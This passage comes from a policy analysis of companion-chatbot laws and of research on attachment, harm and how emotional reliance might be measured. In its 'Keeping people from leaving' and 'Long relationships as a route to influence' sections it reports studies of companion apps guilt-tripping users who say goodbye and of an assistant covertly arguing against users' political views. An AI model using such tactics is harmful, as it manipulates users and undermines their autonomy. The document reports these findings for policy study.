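These factors use the word "designed" much more broadly than people normally do, since a company that merely failed to prevent something isn't usually said to have designed its product to do it. The ability to recall past conversations is a capability, and it could count against a service whatever its makers intended. The department would infer intent from features and omissions, which is probably the only practical way to do it, since few companies would write down that they wanted users to become dependent.

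The test for "emotionally dependent interaction" depends even more on what happens after launch. The department would consider whether features increase emotional intensity across sessions or encourage users to return for reassurance. It would also consider whether the operator tests its safeguards, fixes weaknesses promptly, and keeps them effective through model updates. A service might therefore lose its exemption after an update that weakened its safeguards, even if no one had decided to change its purpose.

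These rules are proposals, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) says public comments may lead to significant changes. The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October. According to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), the rules would take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the act. They would not bind courts in other states.

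### One language tutor, eight answers

The tutor from the beginning of this section has no romantic features and doesn't play a fictional character. It remembers lessons, greets the learner by name and asks about her exam. The table applies each definition to this tutor, but the answers are interpretations of the texts, because no court or regulator has ruled on such a product.

| Law | Model | Does it cover the tutor? | What the answer depends on |
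|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Social-capability | Probably | Whether friendly practice can meet "social needs"; the law has no exclusion for education |
| Washington HB 2225 | Social-capability | Depends on how freely it chats | It can pick up where it left off, but narrowly tailored educational tools are exempt if they don't offer open-ended companionship |
| New York Article 47 | Behaviour-based, with "designed to" | Probably not | It has memory, but one question about an exam is hardly emotion-based or an ongoing personal dialogue |
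| Oregon SB 1546 | Behaviour-based, with "designed to" | Probably not | The same three behaviours, plus an exclusion for software that operates solely for education |
| GUARD Act, 2025 text | Intent-based | Probably | Conversation practice is a simulation of interpersonal interaction |
| GUARD Act, 2026 text | Behaviour-based | Depends on the learner | If she replies that she panicked and cried, she has made an emotional disclosure |
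| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Conversation, with no relational element | Probably | It simulates conversation, and the educational exclusion is for school settings |
| Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | Conversation, with no relational element | Yes, on the basic definition | Each law's exclusions |

California's and New York's laws probably classify the tutor differently, although Morrison Foerster considers that they regulate substantially the same category of systems. That is fair for Replika or Character.AI, which would meet almost any of these definitions. The difference matters for borderline products, whose makers are also the least likely to realize that a companion law might apply to them.

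Small changes to the tutor can change whether a law covers it. If it asked whether the learner felt nervous, then returned in later lessons to her worries about failing, it would have memory, an unprompted emotional question and something like a continuing personal dialogue. It would then look much closer to meeting New York's definition. Oregon's exclusion might also stop applying, because software that regularly discusses a student's anxieties may no longer operate "solely" for education. JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546* suggests that the law's definition of an operator is broad enough to reach a university that runs an AI "tutoring companion". The word "companion" matters, because a university whose tutor only taught grammar would have a good argument for the exclusion.

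If the tutor were sold to schools instead, Colorado's exclusion might apply, but the operator would still have to pass the companionship test. Under the draft rules, personalized dialogue and recall of past conversations are both relevant to that test, and they are also the features that make the tutor better than a textbook. No single factor is decisive, so an ordinary tutor would probably remain exempt, though its operator couldn't be certain in advance.

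The consequences of covering the tutor by mistake also vary, and an overly broad definition is much easier to defend when the duties are light. In California, the tutor's operator would need a crisis protocol, a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, break reminders for known minors and a yearly report. These duties would be a nuisance for a small company, but a learner could keep using the product. Under the GUARD Act, a learner under 18 would lose access to it, and the operator could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for each violation.

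### When a relationship test is a capability test

"Able to sustain a relationship" is a capability test, so laws that use it are not fully separate from compute and capability laws. Before a chatbot's launch, a regulator could apply the test without any real users by opening a few accounts, holding conversations over several days, and checking whether the chatbot could continue them with some warmth. Developers do something similar when they test whether a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Both tests show what a system could do, and both can bring it under a law even if nobody has ever used it that way.

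Unlike a model's knowledge of pathogens, which comes mostly from its training, its ability to sustain a relationship depends heavily on the memory and persona that an operator adds. Developers also set their thresholds for dangerous capabilities high enough that many models fall below them, whereas any reasonably fluent model with stored notes about its user can probably sustain some kind of relationship. As memory becomes a standard feature, a social-capability definition will cover more ordinary products. Europe's compute threshold has a similar problem as large training runs become routine.

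The New York and Oregon laws depend on what a system does rather than what it can do, which brings them closer to the relationship itself. But most of the conduct they list is still the system's, so they apply whether the learner enjoys the question about her exam or finds it irritating. The requirement of an ongoing personal dialogue and the GUARD Act's reference to emotional disclosures go further, because both involve what the user says. But what people tell a chatbot can be a poor guide to what it means to them. A man might describe his mother's illness to a chatbot because he needs help with a letter to her doctor, then never think about the chatbot again. Someone else might exchange only crossword clues with an assistant every evening and be miserable when it shuts down.

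A purely relational trigger would depend on actual use or measured reliance. For example, a law's duties could start once a person had held personal conversations with a chatbot on most days for three months, or once a survey showed that many of its users relied on it for emotional support. None of the definitions in the table works this way. Some also leave out people who form a relationship, such as the man in New York whose chatbot only responds.

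Legislatures have practical reasons not to rely solely on the relationships users actually form. An operator needs a crisis protocol before the first suicidal user arrives, so a duty that began only after three months of use would come too late. If the law measured reliance user by user, the same AI tutor would count as a companion for one learner but not for her classmate, and the operator would have to monitor both to tell the difference. A survey across all users would be less intrusive, but it could miss a small group of very dependent people among many casual ones.

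## Do memory, persistence and emotional reliance predict harm?

Laws on companion chatbots depend on the empirical claims that features such as memory and simulated affection make people attached to a chatbot, that this attachment harms them, and that the harm grows as the relationship continues. But people might become attached to a warm chatbot without being harmed, and a single bad conversation might harm someone who has no attachment to it.

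Experiments provide fairly good evidence that warmth in an AI system increases users' attachment to it, but poor evidence that memory does. The evidence that attachment causes harm is weaker. Much of it comes from comparing heavy users with light users, who may have differed before the studies began. Few of the studies lasted longer than a month, so they provide little evidence about relationships that continue for years.

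### Warmth matters more than memory

Long before today's chatbots, Bickmore and Picard ran a month-long study of a computer agent designed to build relationships with its users. According to *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), they found that this behaviour could affect how much users liked and trusted the agent, and whether users wanted to continue.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the idea with five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B. They created the versions with a "steering vector", an adjustment to the model's internal activity that makes it warmer or colder. The coldest version was formal and distant. The warmest showed humour and simulated emotion, claimed to have lived experiences, and behaved as if it were invested in the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028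 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly varied the topic (emotional matters or British politics) and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

People became more attached to the warm versions than to the cold ones. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated their sadness when conversations ended 6.0 points higher, their sense of being understood 10.3 points higher, and their reliance on the model 2.7 points higher. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, because the warmest version put some people off. A behavioural test gave a less clear result than these self-reports. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, but on average the warm versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

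Memory had much less effect. Participants clearly noticed it, and it moved their view of the model about three points from "tool" towards "friend". But it had no detectable effect on how engaging or likeable they found the model, or on their wellbeing. Even without memory, participants found a warm model 13 points more personalised than a cold one, apparently because warmth gave them the impression that the model knew them.

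*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which memory was a main subject. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing relationship problems with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot remembered nothing between days; for another, it received summaries of earlier conversations; for a third, it received a profile based on a survey. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated exposure than on either kind of personalisation, although personalisation changed how they sought advice and shared information.

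That result has limits. Five days is a short time to build a shared history, and the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary; 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.8 large.) The model had sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations in a pilot, and the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this, so they tested memory in a restrained chatbot. A company that wants people to keep talking might combine memory with very different instructions.

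Memory could also harm people indirectly by changing what the model tells them. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that, over long conversations, memory and user profiles often make models more likely to agree with the user or mirror their views. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* also identifies excessive agreement as a risk. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which overly agreeable advice weakened people's intentions to behave well in conflicts and made them less satisfied with human company. Memory could plausibly lead to harm in this way, but the evidence for each step comes from separate studies.

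Memory plays a larger role in teenagers' own accounts. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots. They argue that memory gives a user and a chatbot something like a shared past, and that this combines with responsive conversation and an apparent personality to make the relationship feel mutual. Posters described comfort, a chance to explore their identity and practice for difficult social situations, but also dependence, guilt and disruption to schoolwork. Knowing that the chatbot was artificial didn't prevent their distress.

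This study can't show how common such experiences are or what caused them. The researchers selected posts with keywords about attachment, distress and overuse, and used a language model to identify posters who were probably aged 13 to 17. The study is still important evidence because the main trials recruited adults, while many companion laws focus mainly on minors.

The trials suggest that the persistent affection described in the GUARD Act is closer to a cause of attachment than the retained information described in New York's law. Memory could still be a useful legal trigger if it tended to occur in warm products, but ordinary assistants have it too.

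### Keeping people from leaving

Some features prolong a conversation without making anyone more attached. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular companion apps replied when a user said goodbye. They ran 200 conversations with each app, using GPT-4o to play the user, and sent a farewell after four pairs of messages. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the chatbot would suffer. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies, so they are evidently avoidable in a companion app.

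In a test of whether the tactic works, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages if the companion replied with a polite farewell, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages if it said it wanted to say one more thing. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed, while needier or more coercive replies provoked anger and some brief retorts. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect of any of the tactics.

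In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. This is good evidence that a chatbot can manipulate someone who has just started using it. The experiments don't show lasting harm, because the outcome was about 80 extra seconds of chat and they didn't track whether people later became dependent.

### Does attachment cause harm?

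Researchers can test whether attachment causes harm by randomly assigning a feature that increases it, since they can't assign attachment directly. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold models, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, and no significant difference in social health. If attachment did serious damage to the average adult within a month, the people with warm models should have done worse. But the warm models increased attachment by only a few points on most measures, so the trial couldn't rule out harm from much stronger bonds.

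The average may also hide a minority who respond badly. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of "dependency formation", because their sadness at parting rose while their enjoyment fell. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. For people who also discussed emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. These numbers are worrying for products with millions of users, but the pattern isn't a diagnosis. Sadness at parting rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to that loss.

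Discussing emotional matters rather than politics left people with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation with the model. Compared with them, the politics group had improved and the emotional group was about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have deprived people of a benefit rather than harming them directly. They hadn't randomly assigned people to one conversation or a month of them, so this comparison is only suggestive.

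*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI that people often cite as evidence of harm. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study, and those who dropped out may have responded differently.

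People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The 10% who used it most showed significant increases in dependence and decreases in socialising. But the researchers set only a minimum amount of use, so these findings are correlational. Loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, or something else may have caused both. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which also covers the trial, reports that people's initial emotional state strongly influenced both their use and their wellbeing at the end. People who had already used companion apps also finished more dependent.

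The analysis adjusted for these starting points, which makes the correlation more persuasive but doesn't establish which causes which. It also measured baseline dependence after the first week of use, when the chatbot may already have had some effect.

The randomised parts of the trial gave mixed evidence on whether human-like chatbots are more harmful. After adjusting for time spent, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than those who used text, with a regression coefficient of −0.11 on a five-point scale. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. However, the engaging voice also kept people talking for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so adjusting for time removes part of the voice's effect.

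The two trials also appear to disagree about personal conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points, more than warmth did. The trials may disagree because they used different comparisons and measures. Kirk and colleagues compared emotional topics with politics and counted acting on the model's advice as reliance. Fang and colleagues compared personal topics with whatever people chose to discuss, and measured distress and perceived need. The evidence is mixed for a legislature that wants to use "personal dialogue" as a trigger.

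Studies of existing users also find that attachment does not always come with harm. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey in which more frequent users were more attached, and more attached users had greater wellbeing but a less clear sense of self. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) found behaviour relevant to overreliance in 63.2% of the companion conversations they examined, but observable harm in 10.5%. The harm figure may be too low because transcripts can miss harm that happens offline.

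None of this rules out severe harm to a few people. An outcome that affected one user in 10,000 would probably not occur in a trial of 2,000. The deaths that prompted many of these laws are the kind of event that such trials would miss. Fraser and colleagues think those cases reveal plausible mechanisms of serious harm, but accept that they don't establish general causation. A legislature could reasonably act on that evidence to prevent rare disasters, but that is a different justification from claiming that companionship usually makes people worse off.

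### What people gain

The evidence for benefits has similar weaknesses. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a companion every day for a week, and their loneliness scores were about 7.6 points lower after sessions than before them, from a starting average of 36.6. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but it fell in the control group too, possibly because people experienced the daily check-ins as caring. The study is therefore better evidence of short-term relief after a conversation than of a lasting reduction in loneliness.

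*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used a tougher comparison, assigning people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial this small could have missed modest benefits or harms. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported a larger effect on their dealings with other people, but the trial had not randomly assigned how they saw it.

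The most serious claimed benefit is that companion chatbots can halt suicidal thoughts. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3%, about thirty people, said it had halted theirs. Of those surveyed, 90% were lonely, a much higher proportion than in comparable student populations. The study had no comparison group, and people who found Replika useless or harmful may have stopped using it before the survey. Individual accounts of harm also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, so it would be a mistake to accept them while dismissing the students' accounts. A law that cuts people off from companion chatbots could remove a real source of help.

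The same person may benefit from a chatbot and become dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. Better measurement won't settle whether the law should protect such people from their chatbot, because that is partly a question about autonomy.

People can also feel helped without being better off later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Personalised advice improved wellbeing in the short term, but had no lasting benefit over unpersonalised advice or casual conversation.

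### Does the harm grow with time?

Companion laws refer to "sustained" relationships and "multiple interactions", which suggests that risk builds up over time. The available studies cover only the beginning of that process.

| Study | Period | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Closeness depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | No overall difference from word games in loneliness or relationships |
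| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Sadness at parting rose in every group; the sense of being understood fell |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly, but there was no comparison with non-users |
| Phang and colleagues, usage logs | 3 months | Emotional content stayed level or fell for most heavy users, and rose for a few |

Kirk and colleagues provide the best evidence that effects build up with repeated use. The gap in reliance between people who discussed emotions and those who discussed politics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. A month with a warm model also raised people's interest in having an AI companion in future by 5.8 points, whereas a single conversation with one had no such effect a month later. Repeated use therefore seems to increase demand even as enjoyment declines, since the warm models' advantage in how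 engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month.

Increased demand doesn't necessarily mean increased harm, and the longest study gives little sign of a general decline among users. Phang and colleagues analysed more than three million ChatGPT conversations, surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. Most people rarely showed signs of emotional use, but a small group did so regularly. The few whose emotional use increased over the three months may be the people lawmakers should worry about, but the study couldn't establish whether the chatbot or events in their lives caused the change.

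The studies also do not distinguish heavy daily use from a long relationship. Fang and colleagues found worse outcomes among people who spent more minutes per day with the chatbot. In a companion law, a "sustained" relationship refers to how long it has lasted. None of these studies covers someone who has exchanged only a few messages a day with an assistant for three years.

### Long relationships as a route to influence

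Another worry is that a chatbot could use a person's trust to change their opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. During the final survey, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them about basic income.

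Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The margin of error for the covert argument ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it may have had no effect.

The covert group was exposed to very little persuasion. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. The median mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But low exposure can't fully explain the result, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded.

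This is evidence against the idea that familiarity alone makes an assistant's passing remarks persuasive. Participants had used the assistant for about twelve weeks by the end, and weekly surveys found no clear growth in the effect. People who had trusted it beforehand moved slightly more than those who hadn't (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Users also noticed the persuasion to some extent. They rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

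The experiment is much weaker evidence about companions. The assistant wasn't designed to express affection or act as a partner, and Velez and colleagues didn't vary how close people felt to it. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive material. People may also be slower to leave a companion they love than an assistant that seems biased.

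The study also didn't test what happens when a familiar chatbot argues openly, because the open argument came from a chatbot in a survey. The most important comparison for relational triggers would isolate the effect of a relationship by giving people the same argument from a new chatbot and from one they had confided in for a year.

The 21-point result still shows that a chatbot can be very persuasive without any relationship. A law meant to limit political persuasion would miss that risk if it applied only to companions. Chatbots may not need a relationship to influence personal choices either, since many people said they followed GPT-4o's advice after one 20-minute discussion.

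### Would a stronger model be a more engaging companion?

If attachment rose reliably with a model's capability, a compute or capability threshold might identify risky companions after all. Kirk and colleagues rated how much 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 sought a relationship with the user, and the average rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. On the scale of their experiment, where 0 was the unmodified Llama model and 1 was the warmest version, the median model from 2025 scored 0.28. Models have therefore been moving towards 0.5, the level at which attachment peaked.

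That trend doesn't show that capability causes warmth. Models became more capable and more sociable over the same years, but developers may have made them sociable by training them on users' preferences in short conversations, where warmth is most appealing. The experiment is more informative because Kirk and colleagues changed how attached people became by using five versions of the same underlying model, with little loss of coherence in tests. Neither a compute threshold nor a weapons test would distinguish the five versions.

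Capability seems to matter more for persuading people than for keeping them from leaving. Akbulut and colleagues report that in earlier research on political arguments, model size and later training had larger effects than personalisation. In a test by Velez and colleagues, one conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions on basic income by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek V3.2, though those models differ in more than capability. De Freitas and colleagues needed only a fixed sentence, which any program could display, to keep someone from leaving.

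None of these trials randomly assigned people to a weaker or stronger model and then measured attachment over weeks. The four-week trials used Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, which are well behind the assistants people use now. A newer model might understand a user's problems better and keep up a convincing personality for longer, so the trials may underestimate the attachment that current products can create. But people liked the warmest version of Llama less than the moderately warm one, so an increasingly affectionate model could also drive them away.

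## Can emotional reliance be measured well enough to set off a legal duty?

A law could set a threshold for emotional reliance, as European law does for training compute. Emotional reliance is the extent to which a person turns to an AI system for emotional support and help managing their feelings. Existing measures can estimate very roughly how common strong reliance is among a large service's users. They are probably accurate enough to justify showing someone a gentle prompt, but they are not accurate enough to be used for deciding who should lose access.

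### Time, visits and questionnaires

Time spent using a system is the easiest measure because operators already log it. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, total time predicted emotional engagement with ChatGPT better than any other factor that Phang and colleagues found, but it predicted individual outcomes only weakly. The correlation between time spent and the change in how much people socialised was −0.217, so differences in time account for just under 5% of the variation.

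Phang and colleagues also surveyed existing users of ChatGPT's voice mode, comparing a random sample with people who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, and only a minority of each considered ChatGPT a friend. A legal duty triggered by two hours of use a day would therefore cover many people practising their Spanish and miss someone who sends one desperate message every night.

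Counting visits to measure emotional reliance would flag people who message a chatbot every night for support, but also everyone who looks up a recipe each evening. It would also miss people who divide their conversations among several apps, since each operator sees only its own logs.

Researchers can ask users about reliance directly, through questionnaires. The trial measured emotional dependence with ADS-9, a scale that averages several answers into a score from 1 to 5. Another scale, LLM-D12, separates emotional dependence on a chatbot from dependence on it for tasks, which can't be done from a log of hours. But a legislature would have to choose the score at which duties begin, and users can decline to answer. If their access depended on the answers, the most attached users would have the strongest reason to lie.

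### Software that reads conversations

The alternative is to have software look for signs of reliance in what people write. Phang and colleagues used 25 classifiers, each of which prompts a language model with a question about a conversation, such as whether the assistant used a pet name. They treated the results as descriptive statistics about groups of users, and warned that the classifiers could misjudge individual conversations. When one flagged message is enough to flag a whole conversation, long conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake because they contain more messages that could be misjudged.

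*From Reliance to Overreliance*, the November 2026 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, is a more careful attempt to define what such software should look for. The paper classes reliance as "overreliance" only when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy, for example because they let the chatbot make important personal judgements for them.

The paper's taxonomy lists 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance and, separately, 35 harms. The harms may affect the individual (distress), a particular relationship, including the one with the chatbot (dependency), or the person's wider social life (isolation). The taxonomy separates behaviours from harms to avoid assuming that everyone who relies on a chatbot is harmed by it. But "emotional dependence" is one of the behaviours and "dependency" is one of the most common harms, so some of the overlap between the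 lists comes from the definitions.

The behaviours also vary greatly in how worrying they are. One is telling the chatbot about private matters, such as one's parents fighting. Another is returning compulsively after trying to stop. A law triggered by any one of the 14 behaviours would cover most of the people in the study.

Nguyen and colleagues judged whole histories because replies that are harmless on their own can do harm when repeated. A chatbot does nothing wrong by comforting someone after an argument with a friend, but it may matter if it does so every week and encourages them to avoid the friend. Three to five people labelled each history, reading its messages in order and in context. Under 10% of users' messages showed any of the behaviours, and five of the 114 histories contained 61% of those messages. A check of randomly chosen replies could easily miss this pattern.

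However, many of the histories were too short to show reliance developing. Among the 63 people whose records had usable timestamps, the median history covered a tenth of a day. The automatic detector also classified one message at a time, with up to five messages on each side for context, rather than judging whole histories.

For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one version of the detector met the paper's standard for satisfactory performance, which included an F1 score of at least 0.70. (F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of real cases found.) No version found any cases of the other two behaviours, compulsive return and no longer needing to talk to other people, though there were only one and five cases to find, respectively. These are among the behaviours a regulator would most want to detect, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that finding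 compulsive use and displaced relationships will require usage records and self-reports as well as text.

Even the successes are less impressive than they sound, partly because the paper reports the best of 24 configurations for each behaviour, chosen on the same data used to score them. One in five test messages was a real example of the behaviour, whereas emotional dependence appeared in only 178 of 12,726 user messages, or 1.4%. In the tests, the best detector for emotional dependence found 78% of real cases and 79% of its flags were right, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the other messages. At the same error rates, only about 18% of its flags would be right across all 12,726 messages. The true figure might be higher, because half of the negative test examples were deliberately difficult.

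### How common is heavy reliance?

The best-known estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. This weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a year, since they may not be the same people each week.

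Anthropic has since analysed about 1.5 million interactions with Claude from one week in December 2025. The Decoder reported that about one in 1,200 showed emotional attachment and one in 2,500 showed "reliance and dependency". Anthropic used the second term for people who seemed unable to manage day-to-day tasks without AI, so the second figure doesn't measure emotional reliance. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the paper behind these figures, found that stronger signs of attachment correlated with more signs that the AI had undermined a person's judgement, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

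Counting ordinary use produces much larger numbers. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support or other mental health help, according to a study described in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). Requests for life advice make up about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, according to an internal OpenAI document reported by the New York Times and described in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026).

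| Source | Estimate | Share of what | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.15% | Users active in a given week | Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT |
| OpenAI | 0.03% | Messages | The same |
| Anthropic | 0.08% | Interactions | Emotional attachment to Claude |
| Anthropic | 0.04% | Interactions | Dependence on AI for daily tasks |
| Faisal | About 15% | Conversations | Requests for life advice |
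| Gawel | Nearly a third | Adults who use generative AI | Use for emotional support or mental health |

A trigger worded as "uses AI for emotional support" might therefore cover some 200 times as many people as one based on OpenAI's idea of heightened attachment. The wording would matter far more than any likely improvement in the detector.

### Most flags would be wrong

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users and OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is correct, so 1,500 of them are strongly attached. The operator has a detector with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the strongly attached users) and 99% specificity (it does not flag 99% of the others). That would be an excellent detector by current standards.

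- Correct flags: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350
- Wrong flags: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985
- Share of flags that are right: 1,350 / 11,335, or about 12%

The detector would also miss 150 affected people. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.86% for even half the flags to be right. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease.

Requiring a second flag in a later week would help if the errors were independent, but they often wouldn't be. A novelist writing dialogue for a lonely man would probably trigger the detector both times. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of their 155 transcripts by hand because they consisted only of role-play, and an operator with millions of users would have to automate that step too.

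A regulator could still use an inaccurate detector to estimate how many people on a service are affected, since it wouldn't need to know which flags were right. If f is the share of users flagged, the estimated share affected is

(f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, f is 1.1335%, and the formula gives back 0.15%. But the result depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the regulator assumed 99% and the true specificity were 99.1%, the estimate would drop to about 0.04%. If the true specificity were 98.9%, the estimate would rise to 0.26%. An error too small for most validation studies to detect could therefore determine whether a service crosses a legal threshold of 0.1%. Counting all users, as China does for some duties, avoids this difficulty but measures only the size of the service.

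How much error a law can tolerate depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the law requires a message suggesting a break or a call to a friend, 9,985 people see one they didn't need. Some will find it patronising, but they can ignore it. If the law requires cutting off access, the same 9,985 people lose a service by mistake, including some who use it for comfort without any problem.

Cutting off the 1,350 people the detector correctly identified could hurt them too. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users of Soulmate, a companion app, reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after it closed. They argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a high-stakes response. They suggest that when someone keeps asking a chatbot to settle emotional questions, it should first ask for the person's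 own view, which seems a sensible response given that the detector is usually wrong.

### The privacy cost

Having staff check each flag would reduce the errors, but the same detector would produce about nine million flags on a service with 800 million weekly users. Staff would have to read the intimate conversations of roughly eight million people flagged by mistake.

California already requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but doesn't specify which methods qualify. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that duties to detect a crisis make operators more likely to keep chat logs and draw sensitive conclusions about users, possibly in conflict with privacy law. Detecting reliance would require more of both, because a pattern of withdrawal from friends may take months of messages to see, while a suicidal statement may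 appear in one. A measure that fits the definition of reliance better therefore also needs a longer record.

Those records would include information about other people. A man who tells a chatbot about his wife's affair also discloses her private life, and she hasn't agreed to have it analyzed. A company could also misuse the results, for example by using a list of its most attached users to decide whom to offer a more expensive subscription. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reusing such signals to increase engagement, and call on operators to collect as little data as possible.

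Some methods are less intrusive. Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers without human readers and stored only the resulting categories, although they linked these to user accounts to follow changes over time. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers write fixed questions that Claude answered about a sample of conversations. Sampling of this kind needn't identify anyone, so it could support a duty on the service as a whole, but an operator couldn't use it to decide which user should see a prompt.

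### Before or after release

Before release, a regulator can check training compute but not reliance, because the product has no users yet. The nearest substitute is to test the model's replies. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company intended in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version.

A law could use such a test as a trigger, but the duty would then depend on the model's behaviour, and a model might pass and still attract users who depend on it. Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. The clinicians who rated replies on emotional reliance and other mental health topics for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

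Evidence of reliance accumulates slowly after a service is released. Phang and colleagues thought even their 28-day trial might have been too short to show meaningful changes in wellbeing. A law that applied only once such evidence existed would come too late to protect the first users. But a measure of reliance could still trigger extra duties, such as an outside audit, for a service the law already covered for some other reason.

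The number of reliant users a company found would also depend on how hard it looked. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with earlier ones as its definitions and methods change. A company that improved its detector might find more reliant users and take on new duties, while a competitor that never looked would report none.

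## Are general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini covered?

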